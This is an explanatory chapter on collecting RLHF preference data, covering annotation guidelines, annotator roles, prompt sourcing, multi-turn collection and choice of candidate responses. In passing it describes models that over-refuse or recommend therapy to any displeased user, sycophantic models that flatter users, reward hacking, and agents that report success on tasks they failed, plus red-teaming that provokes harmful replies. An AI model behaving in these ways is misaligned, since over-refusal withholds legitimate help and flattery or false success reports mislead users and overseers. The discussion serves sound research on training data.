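Guidelines usually contain a list of criteria, their order of priority when they conflict, rules for awkward cases, and worked examples. Mercor, a vendor, offers customers a template called *Example RLHF guidelines* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). In it, annotators rank responses by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order". They also explain their ranking in writing and mention any trade-off, such as choosing a more accurate response that could do some harm.

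### Three real sets of guidelines

OpenAI published an excerpt from the guidelines for InstructGPT's final evaluation, which define each criterion mostly through examples. A helpful response answers the question the user meant to ask and, for example, does not assume that "football" means American football. A truthful response corrects false premises, so if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, it should say that she didn't, not that the reason is unclear.

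In this evaluation, truthfulness and harmlessness usually outranked helpfulness. Annotators could choose the more helpful response only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan application. If two responses were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, annotators gave the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, and marked a tie if they could not tell. For borderline cases, OpenAI told them to ask themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

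For the training data, helpfulness came before truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues explained that putting those two first would have required teaching the model to refuse some requests. They worried that it would also refuse innocent ones, and that the right level of caution differed between customers' applications.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic kept their 2022 guidelines deliberately loose. They wanted to test a training method rather than define helpfulness and harmlessness, so they mostly let annotators interpret those words for themselves. Annotators saw basic instructions in a pop-up window, and for the helpfulness task they could open a longer page with examples. The researchers told them that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only responses that were both honest and helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts. The researchers hoped that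 varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as much value for the money as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

This freedom had limits. Anthropic's researchers talked every day on Slack with about 30 regular annotators and discussed difficult cases as they came up. OpenAI also answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room. In both campaigns, part of the standard annotators followed was therefore in conversations that outsiders cannot read.

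NVIDIA published its HelpSteer3 guidelines in full, and they run to several pages. Annotators first check a list of 11 reasons to skip a task, some of which apply only to certain parts of the dataset. They skip requests for unsafe content, even in fiction, and requests for medical, legal or financial advice. Skipping these prompts avoids most conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness, but it also means the comparisons can teach a reward model little about when a refusal is right.

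For the remaining tasks, annotators rate both responses from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, then choose between them. Overall helpfulness counts most, followed by correctness and coherence. Length and complexity usually matter only if the responses are otherwise tied, and annotators who see no difference should slightly prefer the shorter one.

In one worked example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. The first response correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city. The second names England but gets the date and city right. Annotators should prefer the first, even though it contains more mistakes, because it gets the winner right.

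Even guidelines this detailed can be ambiguous. NVIDIA linked the strength of a preference to the difference between the two helpfulness ratings: 0 to 1 point for "slightly better", 1 to 2 for "better" and 2 or more for "much better". Differences of exactly 1 point and exactly 2 points therefore each fit two labels. Further rules help to separate the levels, but annotators still have to decide some of these cases themselves.

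Annotators' written reasons suggest that the guidelines affected what they looked for. NVIDIA asked annotators to consider whether code responses had enough explanatory comments. About 38% of the reasons for code mentioned length or detail, compared with 31% for general prompts. Wang and colleagues think the extra instruction is the likely cause, but code responses were also about a fifth longer on average, which could explain some of the difference.

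### How two guidelines reverse a label

Bai and colleagues published a pair of responses that shows how much the order of priority matters. The prompt asks for help understanding how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant apologizes, says it doesn't know, and suggests Google. In the other, it confidently explains the Electoral College but wrongly says that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 to win. There are 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270.

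Under OpenAI's training priorities, the explanation ranks above the apology, which contains nothing useful. The explanation has serious errors, but the user at least learns that electors choose the president and that most states give all their electors to one candidate.

Under OpenAI's evaluation guidelines, the apology is the default choice because it contains no false statements. The annotator then checks whether the exception applies. It doesn't, because although the explanation is much more helpful, its errors are not slight. A reader would come away thinking that a candidate needs nearly every elector. The annotator therefore chooses the apology. The resulting preference pair contains the same text, but the chosen and rejected responses are swapped, so training pushes both scores in the opposite direction.

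NVIDIA's annotators would probably choose the explanation, because their guidelines rank a misleading response above one that does not follow the instructions at all. Anthropic's researchers, who wrote this pair as a test, considered the apology better, but their reward model scored the explanation much higher. They suspected this was because they had trained it only on model-written responses.

The reversal happens only if the annotator notices the errors. An annotator who does not know how many electors there are, and does not look it up, will choose the explanation under any of these guidelines.

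### Revising guidelines during a campaign

Labs rarely foresee every difficult case, so they revise their guidelines as they go. A sensible first step is a pilot in which several annotators label the same small set of pairs. Researchers then read the pairs the annotators disagreed on and decide whether someone misapplied a rule or the rule was unclear. They clarify the unclear rules, have annotators label the pairs again, and check whether agreement improves.

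Some revisions remove a question. OpenAI at first asked annotators whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because annotators had to speculate about how someone might use the text. It substituted narrower questions, such as whether a response contained violent content or insulted a protected group. OpenAI also changed other questions, so not every prompt has an answer to each one. For example, annotators marked some training prompts as "ambiguous", while the test set has a category for unclear intent.

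When a lab revises its guidelines, the labels it has already collected still follow the old rules. In the earlier example, a six-week campaign collects 50,000 pairs at $22.50 each. If the lab changes a rule after two weeks, it already has about 16,700 labeled pairs, and relabeling them all would cost $375,000. If the change affects only 5% of them, relabeling those would cost about $19,000, but the lab would first have to find them.

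If the lab does nothing, the reward model learns a blend of the two rules. Suppose annotators chose responses like the flawed election explanation under the old rule and responses like the apology under the new one, and a third of the labels on such pairs are old. The best-fitting prediction is then a 67% chance that the apology wins, which corresponds to a score difference of ln 2, or 0.69. This looks like disagreement among annotators, even if every annotator followed the guidelines perfectly. A lab that records the guideline version with each comparison can detect the problem and drop the old labels or give them less weight.

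Annotators' standards can also shift even when the guidelines stay the same, as they get used to better responses or develop habits. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this annotator drift and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. For instance, a lab could mix pairs from the first week into the fifth week's work and check whether the labels have changed.

Changes in guidelines also make it harder to compare datasets. Annotators' written reasons mentioned correctness in 68% of cases for HelpSteer2 but 49% for HelpSteer3. NVIDIA had limited the reasons to one or two sentences for HelpSteer3, which cut their average length by more than half, so the drop does not necessarily mean that annotators cared less about correctness.

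### Prescriptive and descriptive guidelines

Revising guidelines to reduce disagreement makes sense only if annotators are supposed to agree. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two aims. Under the prescriptive paradigm, annotators apply a standard written by the dataset's designers, whether or not they agree with it. Under the descriptive paradigm, they report their own views, and the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey.

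To test how much the choice matters, the researchers had 60 people in the UK, recruited through Mechanical Turk, label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They randomly assigned the annotators to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. They chose posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Agreement rate | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
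| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None; annotators gave their own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The descriptive group's value is low because chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement.

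The control group is the most useful one for guideline writers. Its members answered the same question as the prescriptive group and had a definition of hate speech, yet they agreed with each other no more than the descriptive group, who gave their personal opinions. The two groups also tended to disagree about the same posts. People given only a short definition apparently fell back on their own views, and only the detailed guidelines changed that.

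The size of the effect may not carry over to preference data. The posts were unusually contentious, which left plenty of room for improvement, and judging one short post is simpler than comparing two long responses. Longer guidelines also take time to learn and consult, and they still can't cover every case.

Under the prescriptive paradigm, high agreement is a good sign because there is supposed to be one right label for each item. Disagreement means an annotator made a mistake or the guidelines need work. However, high agreement doesn't show that the standard is good, since annotators can apply a bad rule consistently. Röttger and colleagues point out that written guidelines at least let outsiders see the standard and object to it.

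In a descriptive dataset, by contrast, agreement mainly shows how far people share a view. An opinion poll is no better when everyone agrees, and coaching respondents until they agreed would ruin it. Disagreement is harder to interpret here, because it could be a real difference of opinion or a careless mistake, and there is no correct label to check against.

Röttger and colleagues warn against collecting data without choosing between these aims, because the result is neither a good survey nor a consistent standard. For example, Anthropic let annotators use their own ideas of helpfulness for its 2022 data, as in a survey, but about 20 people supplied most of the labels, and the reward model merged their views into one score. OpenAI was closer to the prescriptive paradigm, though it still left difficult trade-offs to annotators' best judgment.

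A deeper problem with descriptive data is that people do not always have a view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often make up an answer on the spot or understand the same question differently. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Removing people at random would also reverse some close verdicts, so inconsistency does not explain all of these changes. But average ratings also moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, which suggests that inconsistent annotators lean in a particular direction instead of just adding noise.

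### Three roles for annotators

A lab that has decided whether to seek agreement may still not know why it should accept a label it thinks is wrong. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives three possible answers.

In the extension model, annotators stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case themselves. If the designers disagree with a label, they can overrule it. In the evidence model, annotators know something that the designers do not, about the facts or about what a community thinks, so ignoring them would be irrational. In the authority model, annotators represent the public and have some right to decide how the system behaves, so their decision counts even if the designers have good reasons to disagree.

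Each role leads to a different way of collecting data:

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check labels | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which response best fits company policy? | Designers' own labels; agreement between annotators | One label, usually the majority's |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between annotators | Usually the majority's label |
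| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement or the designers' labels | Keep the share of people on each side |
| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Should the system be able to produce this? | Not by agreement or the designers' labels | By whatever rule is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

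Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI's researchers said they were training the model toward their own preferences and selected annotators partly for agreeing with them. He classifies Anthropic's campaign as evidence because the researchers chose people for their thoughtful conversations and did not screen them for agreement. The second classification is less certain, since letting people interpret "helpful" as they like could also be a way to avoid defining it.

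Labs can run into trouble by mixing these roles, because screening people for agreement with the designers makes sense for extension but removes the independence that authority requires. Vague wording can also confuse annotators. OpenAI told them to make sure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that they could have taken this to mean company policy, community standards or their own opinions. He suggests that such confusion may partly explain low agreement in preference data. He does not test this, but the control group's results in the hate speech experiment are consistent with it.

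### Whether annotators can hold authority

Authority is the most disputed of the three roles. Coyne accepts that a lone annotator has no authority just from doing the job. He thinks a group could acquire authority if its members were a random or representative sample of the population and the developer consented to it. He then answers three objections.

Coyne uses "authority" to mean only the ability to give others a somewhat binding reason to act, on grounds other than expertise. He offers this definition in reply to readers who may find the word too grand for people clicking on responses at home. It answers that objection, but it does not show that any annotators have this ability.

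Another objection is that annotators judge which response is more helpful or harmful, and such judgments can only be evidence. Coyne answers that many cases are so open-ended that choosing is closer to making a decision than to reporting a fact, especially when annotators are asked only which response they prefer. This is only partly convincing, because a stated preference is also evidence of what people want. Whether the answers count as a poll that the developer may ignore or a vote that it must respect depends on what the developer has promised to do with them.

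The third objection is harder to answer. Developers design the whole process and annotators answer to them, so it is unclear how annotators could have independent power over developers. Coyne compares annotators to independent agencies, which governments create and then leave alone. The comparison shows that an organization can give away some of its power, but independent agencies often have legal protection against interference. A lab, by contrast, can change the guidelines, discard a batch or switch vendors if it dislikes the results. In the campaigns by OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA, the developer kept control over which labels to use.

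Coyne's examples of the authority model come from research proposals. In one, jury learning, the person using the system chooses which groups should decide a case and in what proportions. This makes the choice of decision-makers visible but leaves it with the designer.

If preferences are so unstable that a small change in wording would reverse the result, whoever writes the question has made part of the decision. A group with real authority would therefore need some control over the guidelines as well as the labels. The findings of Ghafouri and colleagues do not rule out such authority, since an election can be legitimate even when voters are inconsistent.

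Coyne makes a good case that annotators could hold authority under the right arrangements, but not that the people who label data for commercial labs hold it now. If a lab claims its model reflects the public's decisions but keeps the power to overrule them, it may also appear to share responsibility that still belongs to it alone.

Coyne recommends dividing the work by type of question instead of choosing one role for everything. Annotators could follow the designers' wishes on tone, for example, while people with medical knowledge check drug doses, a community sample judges offensiveness, and a representative group decides how the model should handle political controversies. This would cost more than a single set of guidelines. The lab would also need to decide how much each set of labels counts when they conflict, and Coyne leaves open who should make that decision.

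## Sourcing prompts and holding live conversations

The prompts determine which topics a model trains on, as Lambert points out in the textbook chapter *Preference Data*. If no prompt in a campaign mentions tax, the reward model gets no direct evidence about good tax advice, however careful the annotators are.

The InstructGPT data covered some kinds of task much more than others. About 46% of customers' prompts in the reward model's dataset asked for new text, such as a story, and 11% asked for brainstorming. Only 4% asked for a summary, and 2% asked the model to extract information from a text. Training can carry over to rarer requests, but a lab cannot count on this. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could summarize code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although few prompts asked for either.

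OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0, and compared the results with a model fine-tuned on its own annotators' example answers. The FLAN and T0 models each won less than 30% of the comparisons on customers' prompts. The researchers thought the main reason was that academic collections favor tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' use. The example answers differed too, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap.

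### Where prompts come from

A lab with no suitable users has to ask annotators for prompts. OpenAI did this for the first InstructGPT models because customers of the older GPT-3 seldom wrote instructions. Annotators wrote "plain" prompts about any task they liked, as long as the tasks varied, and "few-shot" prompts, which contain an instruction and several worked examples. They also wrote prompts based on uses people had described when joining OpenAI's waiting list.

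Commissioned prompts can fill a known gap, and a contract can settle who owns them. However, people paid to write prompts write differently from users who need an answer. In its template, Mercor tells annotators to write clear, correctly spelled, open-ended prompts on an assigned topic and to avoid yes/no questions. Real users misspell words, leave out context and ask many yes/no questions.

Prompts from users are more realistic, but they raise the issue of consent. OpenAI showed customers a notice that it might train on their data whenever they used an InstructGPT model on its website. It left out prompts sent through customers' own products, whose users might not have seen the notice, and filtered the training prompts for personal information. A notice is still weaker than a request for permission, because it relies on people reading it and leaving if they object.

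Labs without a product of their own can use public collections. ShareGPT has about 90,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT up to April 2023 and chose to share. WildChat is a similar collection of about a million, ending in April 2024. Wang and colleagues list ShareGPT under a CC0 license, which waives the owner's rights, and WildChat under ODC-BY, which requires credit. These licenses make the collections easy to reuse, but they don't mean that everyone who typed a message expected companies to train on it. ChatGPT also wrote half of each conversation, and OpenAI's terms may limit what other companies can do with that half. The prompts in old collections can also be dated. Wang and colleagues suspect that ShareGPT's users kept their multilingual prompts simple because models were weaker then.

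Ordinary conversations contain relatively few attempts to make a model misbehave, so labs pay people to try. In Anthropic's red-teaming, annotators asked for help with harmful plans, such as robbing a bank, or tried to provoke toxic language. Anthropic warned them about upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task.

At each turn, these annotators picked the more harmful reply and continued the conversation from it. This was a good way to find out how badly the model could behave, but it left a gap in the training data. Suppose an annotator asks for help with a bank robbery, and one reply refuses while the other suggests a getaway route. The pair teaches the reward model that refusing is better. But the conversation continues from the getaway route, so no later pair shows what the assistant should say after refusing, such as how to talk the person out of the robbery.

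Bai and colleagues found that many of their earlier models overreacted to anything sensitive, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They thought this happened because simple refusals were easy to learn and scored well on red-teaming prompts, while the data contained no examples of more sophisticated replies. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly fixed the problem. They advised other labs to have annotators continue conversations from the better reply rather than the more harmful one. This is difficult in practice, because annotators in an early trial were sometimes confused by having to provoke harm while choosing the least harmful reply.

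Models can write prompts too. In 2022, Anthropic showed a large language model about ten good human-written queries and had it produce more. This yielded 369,000 prompts, which Anthropic combined with 137,000 from its annotators' conversations for reinforcement learning, so nearly three-quarters of the prompts at that stage were synthetic. Training was about equally efficient on both kinds. However, the reward model scored the responses to the synthetic prompts, so this does not show that they are as good for collecting human comparisons.

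Synthetic prompts are cheap and avoid most problems of user consent, though the terms of the model that writes them may restrict their use. They also tend to resemble the examples given to that model, so they are unlikely to reveal a need that the lab has not thought of. A lab can get some variety by adding requirements to existing prompts. Lambert's example is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g.

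### How NVIDIA chose the HelpSteer3 prompts

A random sample from a large collection would mostly contain its most popular topics. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA avoided this with stratified sampling, which means dividing the collection into groups and choosing how many items to take from each.

NVIDIA took the general and science prompts from WildChat. It removed prompts that needed code or a language other than English, those shorter than 10 characters (mostly greetings), and those about the chatbot's identity. Software sorted the rest into about 4,400 topics, and a language model rated each prompt's complexity from 1 to 5. NVIDIA then sampled evenly across topics, with extra prompts from the two highest complexity levels.

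These two parts of the preference dataset contain 23,556 samples, or just over five per topic. Suppose that 20,000 of a million prompts are about essays and 50 are about parrots. A random sample of 23,556 would include about 470 prompts on essays and one on parrots, while sampling evenly across topics would give about five of each. Sampling evenly covers more topics, but the result doesn't reflect how often people ask about them.

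The complexity rating counted instructions and constraints, so it was only a rough guide to difficulty. A request for a packing list with eight conditions would probably score higher than "Prove Fermat's Last Theorem", which has one instruction.

NVIDIA took its code and multilingual prompts from ShareGPT and mostly kept that collection's mix of languages. As a result, about 38% of the code samples involve Python (roughly 3,400) and 1% involve Rust (roughly 100), so a reward model trained on this data has far less evidence about good Rust code than about good Python code.

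An automatic filter removed unsafe prompts and responses before annotators saw them. Annotators skipped any that it missed and anything that contained personal information.

Labs also need to remove duplicates, which waste annotators' time and give one request too much weight. For InstructGPT, OpenAI looked for prompts that began with the same long passage. This catches the near-identical prompts of a customer who pastes hundreds of product reviews after the same instruction, but misses the same question in different words. OpenAI also put all of a customer's prompts in either the training set or a test set, so that a model could not do well on the test by learning a particular customer's habits.

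### A live conversation, turn by turn

In a live conversation, the annotator writes each new prompt after reading the model's last reply. Anthropic's annotators typed a message into a chat window and saw two replies, either from one model or from two. They chose the better reply and marked how strongly they preferred it. The chosen reply then became part of the conversation, and they wrote the next message. Some projects show more than two replies, at least on the first turn.

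Suppose an annotator asks how to introduce a new dog to a cat, and the conversation lasts four turns. It produces four preference pairs:

| Pair | Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How should I introduce them? | Start with separate rooms | Feed them together immediately |
| 2 | Everything chosen so far, plus: The cat is hiding. What now? | Leave it a safe place | Pull it out |
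| 3 | Everything chosen so far, plus: How long will this take? | Often weeks, but it varies | Exactly three days |
| 4 | Everything chosen so far, plus: Can you write me a plan? | A gradual plan | A plan that skips the separate rooms |

Here "everything chosen so far" means the annotator's earlier messages and the replies they picked. These turns are only context, so training on the fourth pair does not reward the first reply again.

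The four pairs are not independent. They share an annotator, a topic and much of their text, and the early choices determine what the later ones are about. If this annotator dislikes long answers, all four labels may reflect that. Statisticians have a rough correction for grouped data:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of comparisons, m is the number per conversation, and ρ is the correlation between comparisons from the same conversation. Anthropic had about 162,000 comparisons, with about four per conversation. If ρ were 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would be worth about 162,000 / 1.9 = 85,000 independent ones. The formula applies to estimates of an average, so it gives only a general idea of what a reward model loses.

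Splitting conversations into pairs also gives long conversations more influence, since a ten-turn chat contributes ten pairs and a single question contributes one. A lab can correct this by giving each pair from a long conversation less weight. It should also keep all the pairs from one conversation together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the test set will contain text the reward model has already seen.

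Labels from later turns still seem useful. Anthropic's reward models predicted annotators' choices slightly better on the first turn, but their accuracy was almost constant after that.

The method depends on models that respond quickly. When Anthropic began generating many candidate replies for each message, annotators complained that conversations took longer, and the company raised their pay.

### Filling in a stored conversation

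NVIDIA built the multi-turn part of HelpSteer3 from stored conversations instead of live ones. It kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from other models, so that the dataset would contain no ChatGPT text. Two models then answered the user's last message. Annotators saw the earlier turns with the new replies and compared only the two final answers.

The weakness is that the user's later messages respond to replies that have been replaced. For example, a user might have asked how high a baby gate should be because ChatGPT had suggested one for the dog. If the new reply suggests separate rooms instead, that question no longer follows from the conversation. Annotators may then be judging how well a model handles a confusing conversation.

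Stored conversations let annotators work at any time and let several people judge the same pair, which is how NVIDIA got three to five judgments per sample. NVIDIA collected labels only for the last turn, so a long conversation did not produce several related pairs. Live collection is still better for learning how people respond to a particular model.

### Whether the author should judge

Anthropic's annotators judged replies to their own messages, while NVIDIA's judged replies to messages other people had written. John Schulman, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, called this choice "important and understudied" in 2025, as quoted in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. He suspected that having the same person write the prompts and judge the replies leads to sycophancy, in which a model flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of the truth.

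A user who asks for an opinion on their business plan may prefer a reply that praises it to one that points out that the money will run out in June. Someone with no stake in the plan may find the warning more useful. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) reported that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, but this does not show whether a different judge would have been less swayed by flattery.

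Using a different judge may help less than it seems. Paid annotators often invent their prompts, so they may have less pride at stake than real users. A stranger guessing what the user wanted could also choose the flattering reply on the user's behalf. Strangers can also misunderstand the request. OpenAI's annotators had to infer what customers meant and skip prompts that were too unclear, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the annotators might sometimes have guessed wrong.

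OpenAI's experience with a sycophantic ChatGPT update in 2025 is consistent with Schulman's suspicion. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt its behavior was "slightly" off. The users were judging replies to their own prompts, but the experts may have been too, so the experts' greater experience could explain why their reactions differed.

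To test this directly, annotators could write prompts that include their own opinions or work, then judge pairs of replies in which one is more flattering. Two other people would judge the same pairs. If the prompt writers chose the flattering reply more often than the others did, that would support Schulman. At the earlier estimate of $22.50 for three judgments, 1,000 pairs would cost $22,500, which is little compared with the price of a full campaign.

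Lambert notes that separating prompt writing from labeling makes multi-turn collection impractical, because someone has to choose a reply for the conversation to continue. A lab could get around this by letting the author choose replies during the conversation and having other people label the stored pairs later. Anthropic tried something similar when it had annotators review each other's conversations. It found that author-reviewer agreement was a poor measure of a conversation's quality, because authors who raised difficult topics tended to get lower scores. That is a good reason not to grade authors by agreement, but labs could still use reviewers' labels for training.

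Live collection is harder still for long agent tasks, in which a model might spend an hour editing files or searching the web. Each of the two attempts needs its own copy of the files, and a four-turn conversation could keep the annotator waiting for half a day. Comparing two finished attempts is more practical, but the annotator then has to check the actual work, since an agent may report success at the end of a task it failed. This is easier for the person who wrote the task, because they know the files and what they wanted done. Anyone else would need to run the result or use a list of checks that the task writer prepared in advance.

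## Choosing which responses to compare

A dataset can measure preferences only on traits that differ between the paired responses, such as secular and traditional values in the earlier example. Movva and colleagues call these traits the dataset's "measurable preferences".

This is because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Suppose two responses would otherwise score a and b, and mentioning faith adds t to a response's score. If both mention faith, the difference is (a + t) − (b + t) = a − b, so the comparison provides no information about t, whichever response the annotators choose.

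### Ways to generate candidates

The simplest method is to sample the same model more than once. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a raw score, and a setting called temperature controls how closely the choice follows those scores:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the token's raw score, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the model picks the top one 67% of the time at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 51% at 2. At temperatures near zero, it picks the top token almost every time, so two samples are nearly the same. Labs raise the temperature to get two different responses, but the differences are often shallow. Movva and colleagues found that high-temperature sampling mostly varied style, tone and whether the model refused.

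A lab can also compare responses from sibling models or from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. For Llama 3, Meta paired models trained on different mixes of data so that their strengths would differ.

Using models from several developers adds more variety, but if the better model in most pairs also uses more bullet points, for example, the reward model may learn to reward bullet points. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) guarded against a similar problem in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models. To test whether reward models detect when a response breaks an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u", they took all four responses to each prompt from one model, so that differences in general quality would not interfere. They also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were built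 from.

Some labs produce bad responses on purpose. Lambert gives the example of a prompt for a poem about goldfish in which each sentence starts with g. The lab generates one response with that rule in the prompt and one without it, then stores both under the full prompt. It knows in advance that the second response should lose, so it doesn't need an annotator to choose between them.

The difficulty is making the bad response convincing. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, paired good responses from a weaker model with bad ones from a stronger model, so that polished writing would not reveal which response was better. To get the bad responses, they had a model rewrite each prompt to be slightly off topic, and the stronger model answered the rewritten version. They also tried asking strong models for subtly wrong answers, but this failed. Malik and colleagues found that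 reward models detected factual errors more easily when a model had made them on request than when it had made them naturally. Training on requested errors may therefore prepare reward models poorly for natural ones.

Annotators can also create a comparison by improving a response. For Llama 3, Meta encouraged annotators to improve the response they had chosen, either by editing it or by telling the model what to change. Some prompts therefore had three ranked responses: edited, chosen and rejected. When an edit only corrects a wrong date, the reason for the preference is unusually clear. But editing takes longer than clicking on the better response, and the result includes text that the model would not have written.

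### Easy pairs and near-identical pairs

A pair can teach little because the answer is obvious or because there is hardly anything to choose between. The size of a training update makes this precise. Let p be the reward model's predicted probability that the better response wins, and q the share of annotators who would choose it. A label for the better response pushes the score difference up by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and a label against it pushes the difference down in proportion to p. The average push is

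q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p

So a pair teaches the reward model only as much as its prediction differs from what annotators do. Individual labels vary around that average, and it takes about 4q(1 − q) / (q − p)² labels on similar pairs before the average push is twice its standard error, a rough threshold for telling it from chance. Some invented values show the trade-off:

| Kind of pair | Annotators who choose the better response (q) | Reward model's prediction (p) | Average push | Labels needed |
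|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 98% | 0.01 | About 400 |
| Moderately hard | 80% | 55% | 0.25 | About 10 |
| Near-identical | 52% | 50% | 0.02 | About 2,500 |

Easy pairs are useful only at first, while the reward model's predictions are still near 50%. Pairs of near-identical responses stay noisy throughout training. Lambert shows an example in which ChatGPT asked him to choose between two responses with almost the same content. For Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues dropped the HelpSteer3 pairs that annotators had marked as similar, reducing the dataset from about 40,000 samples to 36,000. But similar wording alone isn't a good reason to drop a pair, since two responses that differ only in a drug dose can be easy for a doctor to judge.

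*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) tested how the mix of candidate responses affects a reward model's accuracy. The researchers generated four responses per prompt, paired the best with a random one, and varied how often the pool contained strong or weak responses. Adding weak responses made the reward model more accurate, while adding strong ones made it substantially less accurate. This suggests that a lab should not discard all its model's poor answers before annotation. But the rejected responses in the test set also had low scores, so some of the gain may have come from making the training data more like the test set.

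### On-policy responses and how they go stale

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, and an on-policy response is one that this model generated. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for responses from the current family of models.

On-policy responses matter because training leads to responses that the old comparisons hardly cover, as with the model that learned to rhyme every poem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this gap as a cause of reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores for responses that fail the real goal.

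*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of repeatedly improving chat models in production, suggests how quickly comparison data goes out of date. A reward model trained on data up to November 2024 correctly predicted 61.9% of choices in a batch from late December. A version also trained on the December batch got 74.2%. On interactive chats, the figures were 54.6% and 66.9%, so the older reward model did little better than guessing. Part of these gaps could come from changes in the annotators or their prompts rather than in the chat model's responses.

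Lambert cites an experiment in RewardBench 2 as evidence that on-policy data is particularly important, but the experiment mainly tested something else. Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an early version of Tülu 3 8B with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward model | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Built on a Tülu model, with Tülu prompts in its training data (9 models) | 59.5–60.7 |
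| Built on a Tülu model, but trained only on another dataset's prompts (2 models) | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (3 models) | 54.5–56.4 |

The other three reward models scored poorly on the benchmark and gave final scores of 38.0 to 56.4.

One of the Llama-based reward models was trained on the same Tülu comparisons as several of the successful ones, yet the language model scored only 56.4 with it. Because the preference data was the same, the gap must come from the model that the reward model was built on. The two reward models trained on other prompts are more relevant to on-policy data, since the Tülu comparisons included responses from the model in training. But those two datasets also had different prompts and labels, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the source of the responses.

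The Llama-based reward models scored highest on the benchmark and were the best at picking one of 16 responses that the Tülu model had already written. They did badly only when the language model was being trained on their scores. Wang and colleagues ran into a similar problem with Nemotron-Cascade, where using prompts unlike those in the reward model's data often made training unstable and sometimes made it collapse.

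Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, varied the source of the responses more directly. They trained three small models with DPO, using either the models' own responses or existing ones from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The same preference model labeled both sets. The table gives each model's win rate against reference answers, adjusted for length:

| Model | Before training | After training on existing responses | After training on its own responses |
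|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

On-policy responses were much better for Llama 3, which had already been through extensive post-training, but worse for the other two models. Zephyr, one of those two, did benefit from them later. After a first round of training on existing responses, a second round on its own responses raised its win rate by 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 for another round on existing ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples, and benefits from its own responses once those are good enough. This fits the order Meta used for Llama 2, which started with public data. The models in the study were small and no person labeled the responses, so it is still unclear when a large lab should switch to on-policy responses.

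### The Community Alignment study

Even fresh responses from the model itself can leave out much of what people want. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Meta, tried to measure how much in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people, matched to the national population, in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). Each of the 15,000 participants saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked one of four responses to each. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers selected the other three to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one in the middle.

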